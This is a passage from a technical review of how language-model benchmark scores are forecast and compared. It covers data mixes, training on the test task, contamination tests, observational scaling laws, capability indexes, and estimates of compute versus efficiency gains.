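The comparison could understate the importance of data, because D already carries some information about it. For example, all the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a tree can use that number to identify the family and, indirectly, its data. But Liu and colleagues chose the features by their effect on errors for the same 92 models, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. Their significance tests compare 50 random seeds and give little indication of how the result would change with a different set of models.

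The trees are also no use for forecasting the scores of larger models, because a decision tree can't extend a trend beyond its data. Its predicted score stays flat for any model bigger than those in the fit.

In the clearest finding about data, models whose training data contained more than about 20% to 25% code tended to do better on HumanEval but worse on Lambada and other language tests. Liu and colleagues suggest 15% to 25% as a compromise. Developers that include a lot of code may differ in other ways too, so the team trained several 460-million-parameter models on mixes that differed only in their share of code. Each was trained on 10 billion tokens, a tenth of a planned full run.

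Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% cut the loss on HumanEval from 1.53 to 1.33. The loss on Lambada rose from 3.41 to 3.43, but this 0.6% increase is well within the variation Choshen and colleagues found between repeat training runs. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that more code lowers the loss on HumanEval, but not that it raises the loss on Lambada.

A second experiment tested the finding that models trained on more web text do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Accuracy fell from 28.9% when web text made up 30% of the training data to 28.0% when it made up 90%. The difference is about seven of the 817 questions, which is too small to confirm the finding.

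Liu and colleagues also checked their findings about architecture for publication bias. Their method, known as PET-PEESE, compares estimates from different benchmarks:

estimated effect = corrected effect + k × standard error

If the least precise estimates are also the largest, k is positive and the corrected effect is smaller than the average. One version of the method uses the square of the standard error. After correction, three popular design choices still had advantages of 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

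This check covers only architecture, so it doesn't test the findings about code or web text. It relies on about six benchmarks per feature and can't account for models that developers never released. Omitted-variable bias could also explain the remaining advantages, because all three design choices are common in recent models, which probably also have better data.

### Inferring a data mix from generated text

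Many developers in the study had not published a full data mix, so Liu and colleagues estimated what each model had trained on from the text it produces without a prompt. They gave the model only the marker that begins a document and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 continuations according to the model's own probabilities. The mix of outputs should therefore roughly resemble the mix of training text.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then discarded incoherent outputs and sorted the rest into categories such as web, code, academic writing and books. On 258 real training documents, it chose the same category as a human annotator 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.746.

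To validate the whole procedure, the team compared generated text with the actual training data for models trained on three open datasets:

| Category | Correlation between generated and actual shares |
|---|---|
| Web | 0.92 |
| Reference works | 0.83 |
| Academic writing | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.68 |
| Books | 0.37 |

The correlation for web text, r = 0.916, rests on only three datasets. Models trained on the same dataset share its actual mix, so they don't provide independent tests. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimated shares are accurate, because it would still be perfect if every model generated half as much web text as it trained on. The result for code, the category that matters most in the study's main finding, is much weaker.

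Liu and colleagues used the generated text to supplement published data mixes. Forecasters can reasonably use this method to compare open base models whose training data is undisclosed. It is much less suitable for closed chat models, because post-training changes what they write and their developers rarely let users sample from an empty prompt. The method also gives no information about the total number of training tokens.

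Generated text can still provide clues about a model's training data. Qwen2-72B, given no prompt, wrote a set of multiple-choice questions about the price of cinema tickets, and the Phi and SmolLM models produced unusually many question words. This suggests that their training data included material resembling the benchmarks.

### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how much comparisons between models are affected by training on the test task. This means training on data that resemble a benchmark's tasks, such as other multiple-choice questions. The researchers consider this legitimate. It differs from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions appear in the training data.

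They evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and known token counts, and fitted:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c0) + θ × new

Here r is the score from guessing, c0 is the log compute at which models start to beat it, and "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The team chose that date because that is when technical reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining. With the same compute, newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

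The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 problems for mathematics. This gives every model about the same amount of task training, so task training no longer varies with compute or date in the bias formula. The method works only if there is enough shared training that any earlier task training no longer matters.

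| Benchmark | Lead of newer models, in points | Size of gap after equal fine-tuning | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

The gap on MMLU and GSM8K closed mainly because the older models improved, often from the accuracy of random guessing. To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only some copies of the older models. This created gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the original ones. Fine-tuning all the copies then removed these gaps.

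The newer models' lead also depended on the question format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are normally scored by comparing how probable the model finds each possible answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no lead in that format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the options were listed and the model had to answer with a letter. MMLU normally lists the options, and removing them cut the newer models' lead to less than a point. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation.

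The evidence on GSM8K is harder to interpret. In a separate analysis, the team split the lead of newer models into a part due to task training and a part due to everything else. The estimate for the second part was zero on GSM8K, but its standard error was 3.2 points, so other improvements could still be worth several points. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems also teaches a model some mathematics. If newer models lead because their developers trained them on more mathematics, the lead reflects a real ability, even though it didn't come from more compute.

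The gaps that remain on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 could reflect real progress or an imperfect adjustment. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points after fine-tuning and was no longer significant.

Task training changes the shape of the scaling curve as well as the gap between old and new models. Before fine-tuning, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%.

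Undisclosed training data also changes what a family constant measures. On the original tests, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at every level of compute, and the Pythia models all scored near chance. After equal fine-tuning, the three families followed almost the same curve. The differences between the original constants therefore mostly reflected exposure to the test format rather than general efficiency.

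The adjustment took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, far less than retraining the models, but it requires access to their weights. The newest models in the study date from mid-2024, and developers now do much more task-specific training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an alternative that uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of labelled practice questions. This method made model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agree more closely, much as equal fine-tuning does.

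### Testing for leaked questions

Contamination calls for a different test, because a leak raises scores on one benchmark without improving similar ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025, a set of competition problems published in February 2025. They used MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, for comparison. If scores on both tests follow sigmoids in compute, their logits should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other. The regression is:

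logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × after

"After" is 1 for models released after the AIME problems and 0 for earlier ones. All the models are newer than MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on its questions, but only the later group could have trained on the AIME questions. A positive γ means the later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The test doesn't require knowing a model's training compute, so it also works for closed models.

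With 90 models, the estimated shift γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence of a shift, but it is not evidence that there was none. Assuming a standard two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.4 times the estimate. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the true shift were at least about twice the estimate. Zhang and colleagues accept that modest contamination is possible.

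An average over 90 models could also hide a few badly contaminated ones. If later models had also trained on more of the MATH-500 questions, their higher MATH-500 scores would mask the effect of leaked AIME questions. A significant result would have been ambiguous too, because later models may have better training for long competition problems.

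## Using benchmark scores in place of training compute

A forecaster can predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks, instead of from its training compute. This requires no token count, so the fit can include models such as GPT-4, whose parameter and token counts are both undisclosed. Ruan and colleagues call this an observational scaling law. A developer can't use it alone to estimate how much compute a future model will need.

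### From a table of scores to a prediction

The method starts with a table that has a row for each of the 77 base models and a column for each of eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, HumanEval and XWinograd, a multilingual test of language understanding. Ruan and colleagues then take three steps:

1. Summarise the table with principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models (the first component), then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They keep three components, S1 to S3.
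2. Take the models with known scores on a target task and fit logit(target score) = α + β1 × S1 + β2 × S2 + β3 × S3.
3. Put a new model's benchmark scores into the formula to predict its score on the target task.

The first component is close to an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the table. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects code. Together, the three account for about 97% of the variance.

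These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The models range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and when models differ this widely in overall ability, any set of benchmarks will be strongly correlated. Principal component analysis also finds components in any table, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the method is not a testable model of the data. The components should instead be judged by whether they predict scores left out of the fit.

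Since each component is a weighted sum of scores, the fitted formula can also be written in terms of the benchmarks themselves. One of the published formulas predicts GSM8K scores when the prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning first:

logit(GSM8K) = 5.03 × MMLU + 2.04 × ARC-Challenge − 0.10 × HellaSwag + 0.96 × WinoGrande + 1.75 × TruthfulQA − 2.39 × XWinograd + 2.58 × HumanEval − 4.77

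Scores run from 0 to 1, and the inputs exclude GSM8K because it is the target. Mistral 7B is a good example because its developer didn't publish a token count. Its scores, in the order of the formula, are 0.642, 0.600, 0.833, 0.786, 0.422, 0.782 and 0.274. The formula gives a logit of −0.07, or a predicted GSM8K score of 48%.

The individual weights mean little, because the benchmarks are so strongly correlated that a fit can raise one weight and lower another with almost no effect on its predictions. The weight of −2.39 on XWinograd therefore doesn't imply that models get worse at mathematics as they get better at language. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless use the weights to suggest that programming ability drives performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. HumanEval does have a large weight in both of their agent formulas, but the weight on GSM8K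 is −0.42 in one and +2.28 in the other.

### Llama 2-equivalent FLOP

A sum of weighted scores is hard to interpret, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a reference family would need to do equally well. They chose Llama 2. Let P be the predicted logit. They fit a straight line to the Llama 2 models alone:

P = w × log10(C) + b

They then solve it for the compute at which a Llama 2 model would have the same P as model m:

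log10(equivalent C) = (P − b) / w

For the GSM8K formula, w is 2.04 and b is −5.53, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP. Mistral 7B's P is −0.07, so log₁₀(C) = (−0.07 + 5.53) / 2.04 = 2.68, and C is about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP. By this measure, Mistral 7B falls between Llama 2 13B (1.6 × 10^23) and Llama 2 70B (8.4 × 10^23).

The table applies two of the published formulas to five models.

| Model | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Llama 2-equivalent, GSM8K | Llama 2-equivalent, two-digit multiplication |
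|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.9 × 10^22 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5.1 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Mistral 7B | Unknown | 4.7 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^23 |

A model's equivalent compute depends on the task. CodeLlama 34B, which had extra training on code, has three times as much Llama 2-equivalent compute on multiplication as on GSM8K. A forecaster should therefore name the task when quoting a model's equivalent compute.

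The equivalent figure is also not an estimate of the compute that a developer actually used. If Mistral 7B had taken 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have trained on nearly 11 trillion tokens. It may instead have had a better training recipe than Llama 2. Entering the equivalent figure in a compute column would make a fit of scores against compute circular.

### Where token counts return

Predicting one benchmark score from others uses no token counts. Converting to equivalent FLOP uses only Llama 2's token count. If the true count were half the published one, every equivalent-FLOP figure should be halved, but the predicted scores would stay the same.

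Comparing how efficiently developers use compute requires the training token count for each model. By the GSM8K formula, Gemma 7B matched a Llama 2 model with 2.7 times its compute, while BLOOM matched one with only a tenth of its compute. This ratio can't be calculated for Mistral 7B because its token count is missing.

Token counts are also needed to show that the components rise with compute. The theory is that each component is a straight line in log compute within a family, with a slope and a constant that differ between families. Ruan and colleagues found an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) above 0.9 for the first component in each family they could compare this way. This is weak evidence for families with few models, because three points with no real relationship would have an R² above 0.9 about one time in five, if their values are independent and normally distributed.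 The fits for Pythia and OPT are more convincing because each family has eight sizes. The fit was generally looser for the second and third components.

Forecasting a future model's score from its compute also requires this link. In the formula, a score of 90% on GSM8K is a logit of 2.20, which corresponds to 6.1 × 10^24 Llama 2-equivalent FLOP. A developer using Llama 2's recipe would need that much compute, though this estimate extrapolates to seven times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. A developer with Gemma's efficiency would need about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming Gemma's advantage holds at larger scale. We can't tell from the benchmark scores of existing models how efficient the next recipe will be.

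### How well the predictions held up

Ruan and colleagues fitted their laws to the 47 weaker models and predicted the performance of the 30 stronger ones, using the training compute of Llama 2 7B as the dividing line. Dividing the models this way therefore required token counts, though the fitted formula did not. The test included four tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent, meaning that small models fail almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. On two of them, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the components gave much better predictions than training compute did, even though most of the weaker models scored near the bottom.

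The other two tasks were arithmetic. With the usual compute cutoff, many of the models in the fit already scored near 100%, which made the prediction too easy. The team lowered the cutoff to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute and removed GSM8K from the inputs, and the components still did better. They also tried higher and lower cutoffs for the four tasks, and tried splitting the models by accuracy instead of compute. The components had the lower overall error in seven of the eight comparisons.

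The team used three components partly because three gave the best results across most of the experiments, so the reported errors are probably a little too low. But two components also predicted better than compute, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on using three. On BBH, compute alone gave reasonable predictions, possibly because averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise.

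Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. The most useful check came that September, when they tested the formulas on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas extrapolated well on the emergent tasks. For GSM8K without written reasoning, their predictions were somewhat off, but still closer than predictions based on training compute.

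Publishing the formulas in advance rules out adjusting them to fit the new models, but each prediction still used the new model's own scores on the standard benchmarks. The test therefore shows that the relationship between benchmarks held for several months, not that the formulas could have predicted in May how good September's models would be.

For agent tasks, the team used scores from 2023 and early 2024 on two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, and accurately predicted their scores from those of weaker models. They could not have done this with training compute, because neither developer had disclosed the figures needed to calculate it. But the test held out very few models. When the team held out the top fifth on AgentBench, which is a harder test, the formula somewhat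 underestimated the best models.

Observational laws can also reduce the number of models that need to be evaluated. Twelve of the 47 models, chosen so that their components covered the range well, produced curves nearly as accurate as those from all 47. Curves from randomly chosen models were much less accurate, even with 16 models.

### Errors in the input scores

Random noise in benchmark scores flattens the fitted slopes when the scores are used as inputs, just as random errors in token counts do in a fit on compute. Combining several benchmarks averages out some of this noise.

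Errors shared by many benchmarks are a bigger concern, because averaging doesn't remove them. For example, newer models' seven-point lead on MMLU came mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions. In the GSM8K formula above, seven extra points on MMLU add 0.35 logits, which raises a prediction of 50% to 59%. A model that had learned only the multiple-choice format would get this higher prediction without being any better at mathematics. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for benchmark contamination or for differences in efficiency between models of the same family.

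Several later methods again model differences between families. Sloth and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) both combine these differences with a few underlying capabilities. They are designed to predict scores from a model's size and training, so they need the inputs that an observational law avoids.

### When benchmark scores are missing

An observational law doesn't require token counts, but it does require benchmark scores, which can also be missing. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of the scores in their table because they could run the tests on open models themselves. They filled each gap with the benchmark's average, calculated the first principal component, replaced the filled values with those the component predicted, and repeated the process until the values converged.

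Filling in missing scores from the first component is harmless when only a few are missing, but misleading when most of the table is empty. Every filled value lies exactly on the first component, so a table with four-fifths of its values filled this way would seem to have one dominant component even if the true scores did not. Methods for sparse tables instead fit only the scores that exist.

In an early example, *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted benchmark scores with a technique from film recommendation systems. They collected scores for 72 models on 29 tasks from papers, model cards and leaderboards, covering 56% of the model-task pairs. Their simplest method, matrix factorisation, gives every model and every task a short list of numbers. To predict a model's score on a task, it multiplies the two lists entry by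 entry and adds the results. The software adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the known scores. A second version uses a neural network and can include facts such as parameter counts when available.

They first tried matrix factorisation on a public leaderboard with 68 models and 16 tasks. With half the scores hidden, it predicted a model's exact rank on a task 10% of the time and came within two places 39% of the time. On their own table, the figures were 45% and 84%, but the two results aren't directly comparable because ranks are easier to match when there are fewer models. They also found that the same model's score on the same task often varied between sources, typically by up to 10 percentage points, so even a perfect method could not predict these scores exactly.

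### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler formula with one number for each model:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is a sigmoid, C_m is the capability of model m (not its compute), and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b (not a token count). A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The formula comes from item response theory, which testing experts use to compare students who took different exams.

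It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1:

- Model A took only the easy test and scored 50%, so its capability is 0.
- Model B scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, a logit of −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3.
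- Model C took only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability is 3.

The formula then predicts that A would score 5% on the hard test and C would score 95% on the easy one. Both predictions depend on model B. If B had trained specially for the easy test, the fit would overestimate the difficulty of the hard test, and therefore C's capability. Real data include many models that link tests as B does, so the scale depends less on any one model.

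Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a small penalty on large values to keep the fit stable.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the capability scale, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The team therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has one of 2.65.

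They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these models help little in comparing benchmarks and their own capabilities are uncertain. Changing this rule made little difference to the results. However, the rule means the scale covers mostly well-known models, which people test more often.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is harder to estimate. When every model scores close to zero, all the data lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, where slope and difficulty are nearly impossible to separate. A score of 2% is a logit of −3.9, so the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 above the model's capability if the slope is 1, but only 1.9 above it if the slope is 2. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, using those difficulties to forecast when models will reach 50% would give dates that are too late.

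Summarizing each model with one capability number works fairly well. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, though it had been fitted to those same scores. In a tougher test, the team fitted a line from capability to the log of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models, and it had an R² of 0.85 on the rest. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62.

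The largest errors came from models being better at some kinds of task than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single capability score can't represent such specialisation. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included, so splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight.

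The fit makes no assumption about compute, so Ho and colleagues had to add a separate link in order to study efficiency:

C_m = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP. They estimated k within three Llama families, whose compute is known, using four models in each. The estimates were 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. These differences greatly change how much compute a capability gain requires. Raising capability by one unit, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, takes 150 times the compute with Llama 2's value of k and 4,200 times with Llama 3.1's.

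### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, which employs several members of that team, maintains a continuously updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks in September 2026, many of them agent benchmarks. The index leaves out models released before 2023 because they have too few scores.

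The index's statistical method has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a Bayesian fit now gives each model a range of plausible values, and the published figure is their average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no uncertainty and every other range is relative to them. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, has an index of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

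Scores near 0% or 100% fall on the flat ends of the sigmoid and contain little information about a model's capability, so each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit also uses a smaller noise term near 0% and 100%. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores zero. Where the share of faulty questions is known, it also sets the highest achievable score to 100%. The adjustment for faulty questions can matter a lot, as with the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which had errors in about 40% of its questions.

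The benchmarks differ widely in how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A forecaster could mistake the rapid rise on ARC-AGI for a sudden jump in capability.

In a fit to public models, the index is most useful as the output, with compute as the input. It covers a much wider range of models than any single benchmark, so forecasters can keep models that score near the guessing level or near 100% on one benchmark. But this fit still needs token counts. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed ones. Since most models with known compute are open, the fit may overstate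 how much general capability a given amount of compute produces. Developers may also report scores selectively, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

### Reasoning models and agents

The models in Ruan and colleagues' study came before reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning and long written reasoning to solve hard problems. The broadest later test is in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The benchmarks emphasize mathematics, coding, agents and knowledge.

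They compared 84 combinations of methods and transformations. Among those that could predict every missing score, the best converts scores to logits and describes each model and each benchmark with two numbers. It alternates between solving for the benchmarks' numbers with the models' held fixed and the reverse. When they hid some known scores and predicted them with this method, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Using more than two numbers made the predictions worse. In the largest parts of the score table with no missing entries, two components explained over 90% of the variance.

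The median error of 4.6 points is close to the noise in public scores. Repeating a test can change a model's score by one to three points, and using a different testing program can change it by more than five. Still, half of the errors are larger, and a few points can decide the order of leading models.

A test on 27 newly released models is more relevant to forecasting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each model's other scores from five known ones and a table that contained only earlier data. The median error was 4.8 points, barely higher than for the randomly hidden scores. They also searched for the five most informative benchmarks and reduced the error to 3.9 points with GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. They chose these five and measured the error on the same table, so the error would probably be higher for new models.

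The gaps in the table are not random, because developers and evaluators concentrate on popular models and benchmarks. The original collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the cells had scores. To get a denser table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicates and required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark. Requiring 16 per benchmark would have left 53 models and 53 benchmarks, with nearly half the cells filled. Accuracy was similar under all the rules they tried. But they tested the method by hiding published scores, so the results can't show how well it predicts scores that nobody measured or that a developer withheld.

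*APTBench* (2025) found that models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a coding test, were poor predictors of their performance as agents. This seems to contradict Ruan and colleagues' results on AgentBench, but the difference is probably due to the range of models. Ruan and colleagues' models scored from 26% to 86% on MMLU, while the mainstream models in *APTBench* had similar general scores but ranged from about 20% to over 60% on SWE-bench Verified. General benchmarks can distinguish weak models from strong ones but may not distinguish between strong ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's better results came from a table that included harder benchmarks and other agent tests.

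Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether the first component of benchmark scores has come to explain less of the variance over time. On MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Scores on some of these benchmarks were also near the maximum by then, which weakens correlations whatever the models' underlying abilities. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

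Krakauer also warns that pooling models from different years inflates the correlations, since later models are better than early ones at everything. Epoch AI makes the same point about its comparison of 15 benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields. For a forecaster who wants to rank this year's leading models on a new agent task, correlations among this year's models matter more than correlations over several years.

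The relationship between benchmark scores and compute can change even when benchmarks still predict one another. Epoch AI found that the highest index value rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A fit that predicts one score from others can still work after such a change, because its inputs include the new models' higher scores. But anyone who infers pretraining compute from scores using a relationship fitted to older models would mistake any gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning for the effect of extra pretraining compute.

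## Separating compute from gains in efficiency over time

Newer language models score higher than older ones partly because developers use more compute and partly because they get more out of each unit of it. Forecasters want to separate the two to predict what will happen when spending on training stops growing. Progress should slow if most of the gains came from compute, but scores could keep rising if most came from efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers the extreme case, in which better software alone sets off very rapid progress while total compute stays constant. METR (2026) needs the split for a related reason, since measuring how much AI systems are speeding up AI research requires estimating what the other inputs contributed.

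The split is hard to estimate because compute and efficiency rose together. Suppose scores rise by G logits while compute grows by a factor of R, and the slope is β logits per tenfold increase in compute. Compute then explains β × log10(R) of the gain. Efficiency explains the rest, which is equivalent to a compute multiplier of:

M = 10^(G/β) / R

Suppose scores rose by 2 logits while compute grew 100-fold. A slope of 0.8 logits per tenfold increase in compute gives an efficiency multiplier of 3.2, while a slope of 0.6 gives 22. A 25% error in the slope therefore changes the efficiency estimate by a factor of about seven.

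### The MIT regression

Mertens and colleagues, a team at MIT, made the most detailed attempt at this split with public models. They fitted:

logit(score) = constant + β × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score is MMLU-Pro accuracy, adjusted for guessing. The period effect captures efficiency gains shared by the whole field over three periods between October 2022 and March 2025. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the residual captures whatever is particular to one model.

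Most of the 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists parameter counts but no token counts. The team collected and checked the token counts by hand, looking first in model cards and then in release papers. They gave fine-tuned models the token count of their base model. The leaderboard has no closed models and lacks some of the largest open ones, so the team added scores for 87 models from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. Developers reported some of those scores themselves. For 16 models, the token and parameter counts are estimates from LifeArchitect.AI.

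The fitted slope is 0.789, and the regression explains 53% of the variation in scores. Compute accounts for 32 percentage points of that and developer effects for about 14. The results barely changed with quarterly periods, a smooth time trend or a slightly asymmetric S-curve.

### From coefficients to compute multipliers

A period effect of δ raises a model's logit by δ. Raising it by the same amount with compute alone would take δ/β powers of ten, so:

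M = 10^(δ/β)

For the last period δ is 0.692, so a developer in the first period would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5 times the compute to match a typical model from the last. Spread evenly over the roughly 20 months between the middles of those periods, that is about 3.5× a year. But δ for the middle period is 0.702, so all of the measured progress came between the first and middle periods.

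The same formula converts developer effects into multipliers. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek's multiplier is 2.3, and Microsoft's and NVIDIA's are both about 61. Estimates for closed developers are much less certain. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, but its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to about 550, even with the slope held fixed.

These multipliers are sensitive to errors in the slope because it is in the exponent. If random errors in recorded compute had shrunk the slope to 0.71 times its true value, as errors within a factor of 10 would in the earlier example, the true slope would be 1.11. With δ unchanged, the shared gain would fall from 7.5 to 4.2. Each multiplier M would become M^0.71, so the largest would fall most, with Microsoft's dropping from 61 to 18.

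In practice δ would change too, because the regression chooses it to fit whatever the slope leaves unexplained. If d is the average rise in log10 compute between periods for the same developers, then:

corrected δ = δ − (corrected β − β) × d

Mertens and colleagues don't report d. If compute rose tenfold, the shared gain would be only 2.2×. If compute halved, because developers released more small models, the gain would be 5.1×. Sampling error alone also leaves M uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 2 to 25, based on the standard errors of δ and β and assuming the two are independent.

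The team's separate fits to major developers show how much the choice of models matters. The published coefficients for the last period imply:

| Models in the fit | Slope β | Period effect δ (standard error) | Shared gain M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 (0.13) | 7.5 |
| Major developers, 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 (0.23) | 2.2 |
| Major developers, smaller half | 1.10 | 0.26 (0.47) | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger half | 0.47 | 0.80 (0.27) | 51 |

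The efficiency gain is 30 times larger in the last row than in the row above it. Some of that difference may be real, if new methods help large models more. But noisier records could explain the larger models' low slope, and they would also inflate the estimated efficiency gain for those models.

Errors in compute also end up in the residuals. Mertens and colleagues found that, within the main developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as reasons. Even if every model were equally efficient, errors in recorded compute within a factor of 3 would create an apparent spread of about 5.5×, and errors within a factor of 10 would create a spread of about 36×.

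On MATH Level 5, where the attainable score at a given size rose especially fast, the shared gain was 11× and the spread between models was 186×.

### How much of the frontier gain came from compute

The study's best-known conclusion is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. That figure divides up a model's level of performance, so it depends on the amount of compute chosen as the zero point. The change between two models is easier to interpret. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 logits. They attribute 2.9 logits to compute, more than the whole gain, and another 1.0 to shared progress and OpenAI's developer effect. These estimates fit the observed gain only if GPT-4.5 is unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which lowers its score by 1.3 logits relative to Llama 2 70B's standing among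 Meta's models.

This result depends heavily on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which the study records as 10^27.6 FLOP (4 × 10^27), one of the LifeArchitect.AI estimates. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in 2025 it judged that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less to train than Grok 4.

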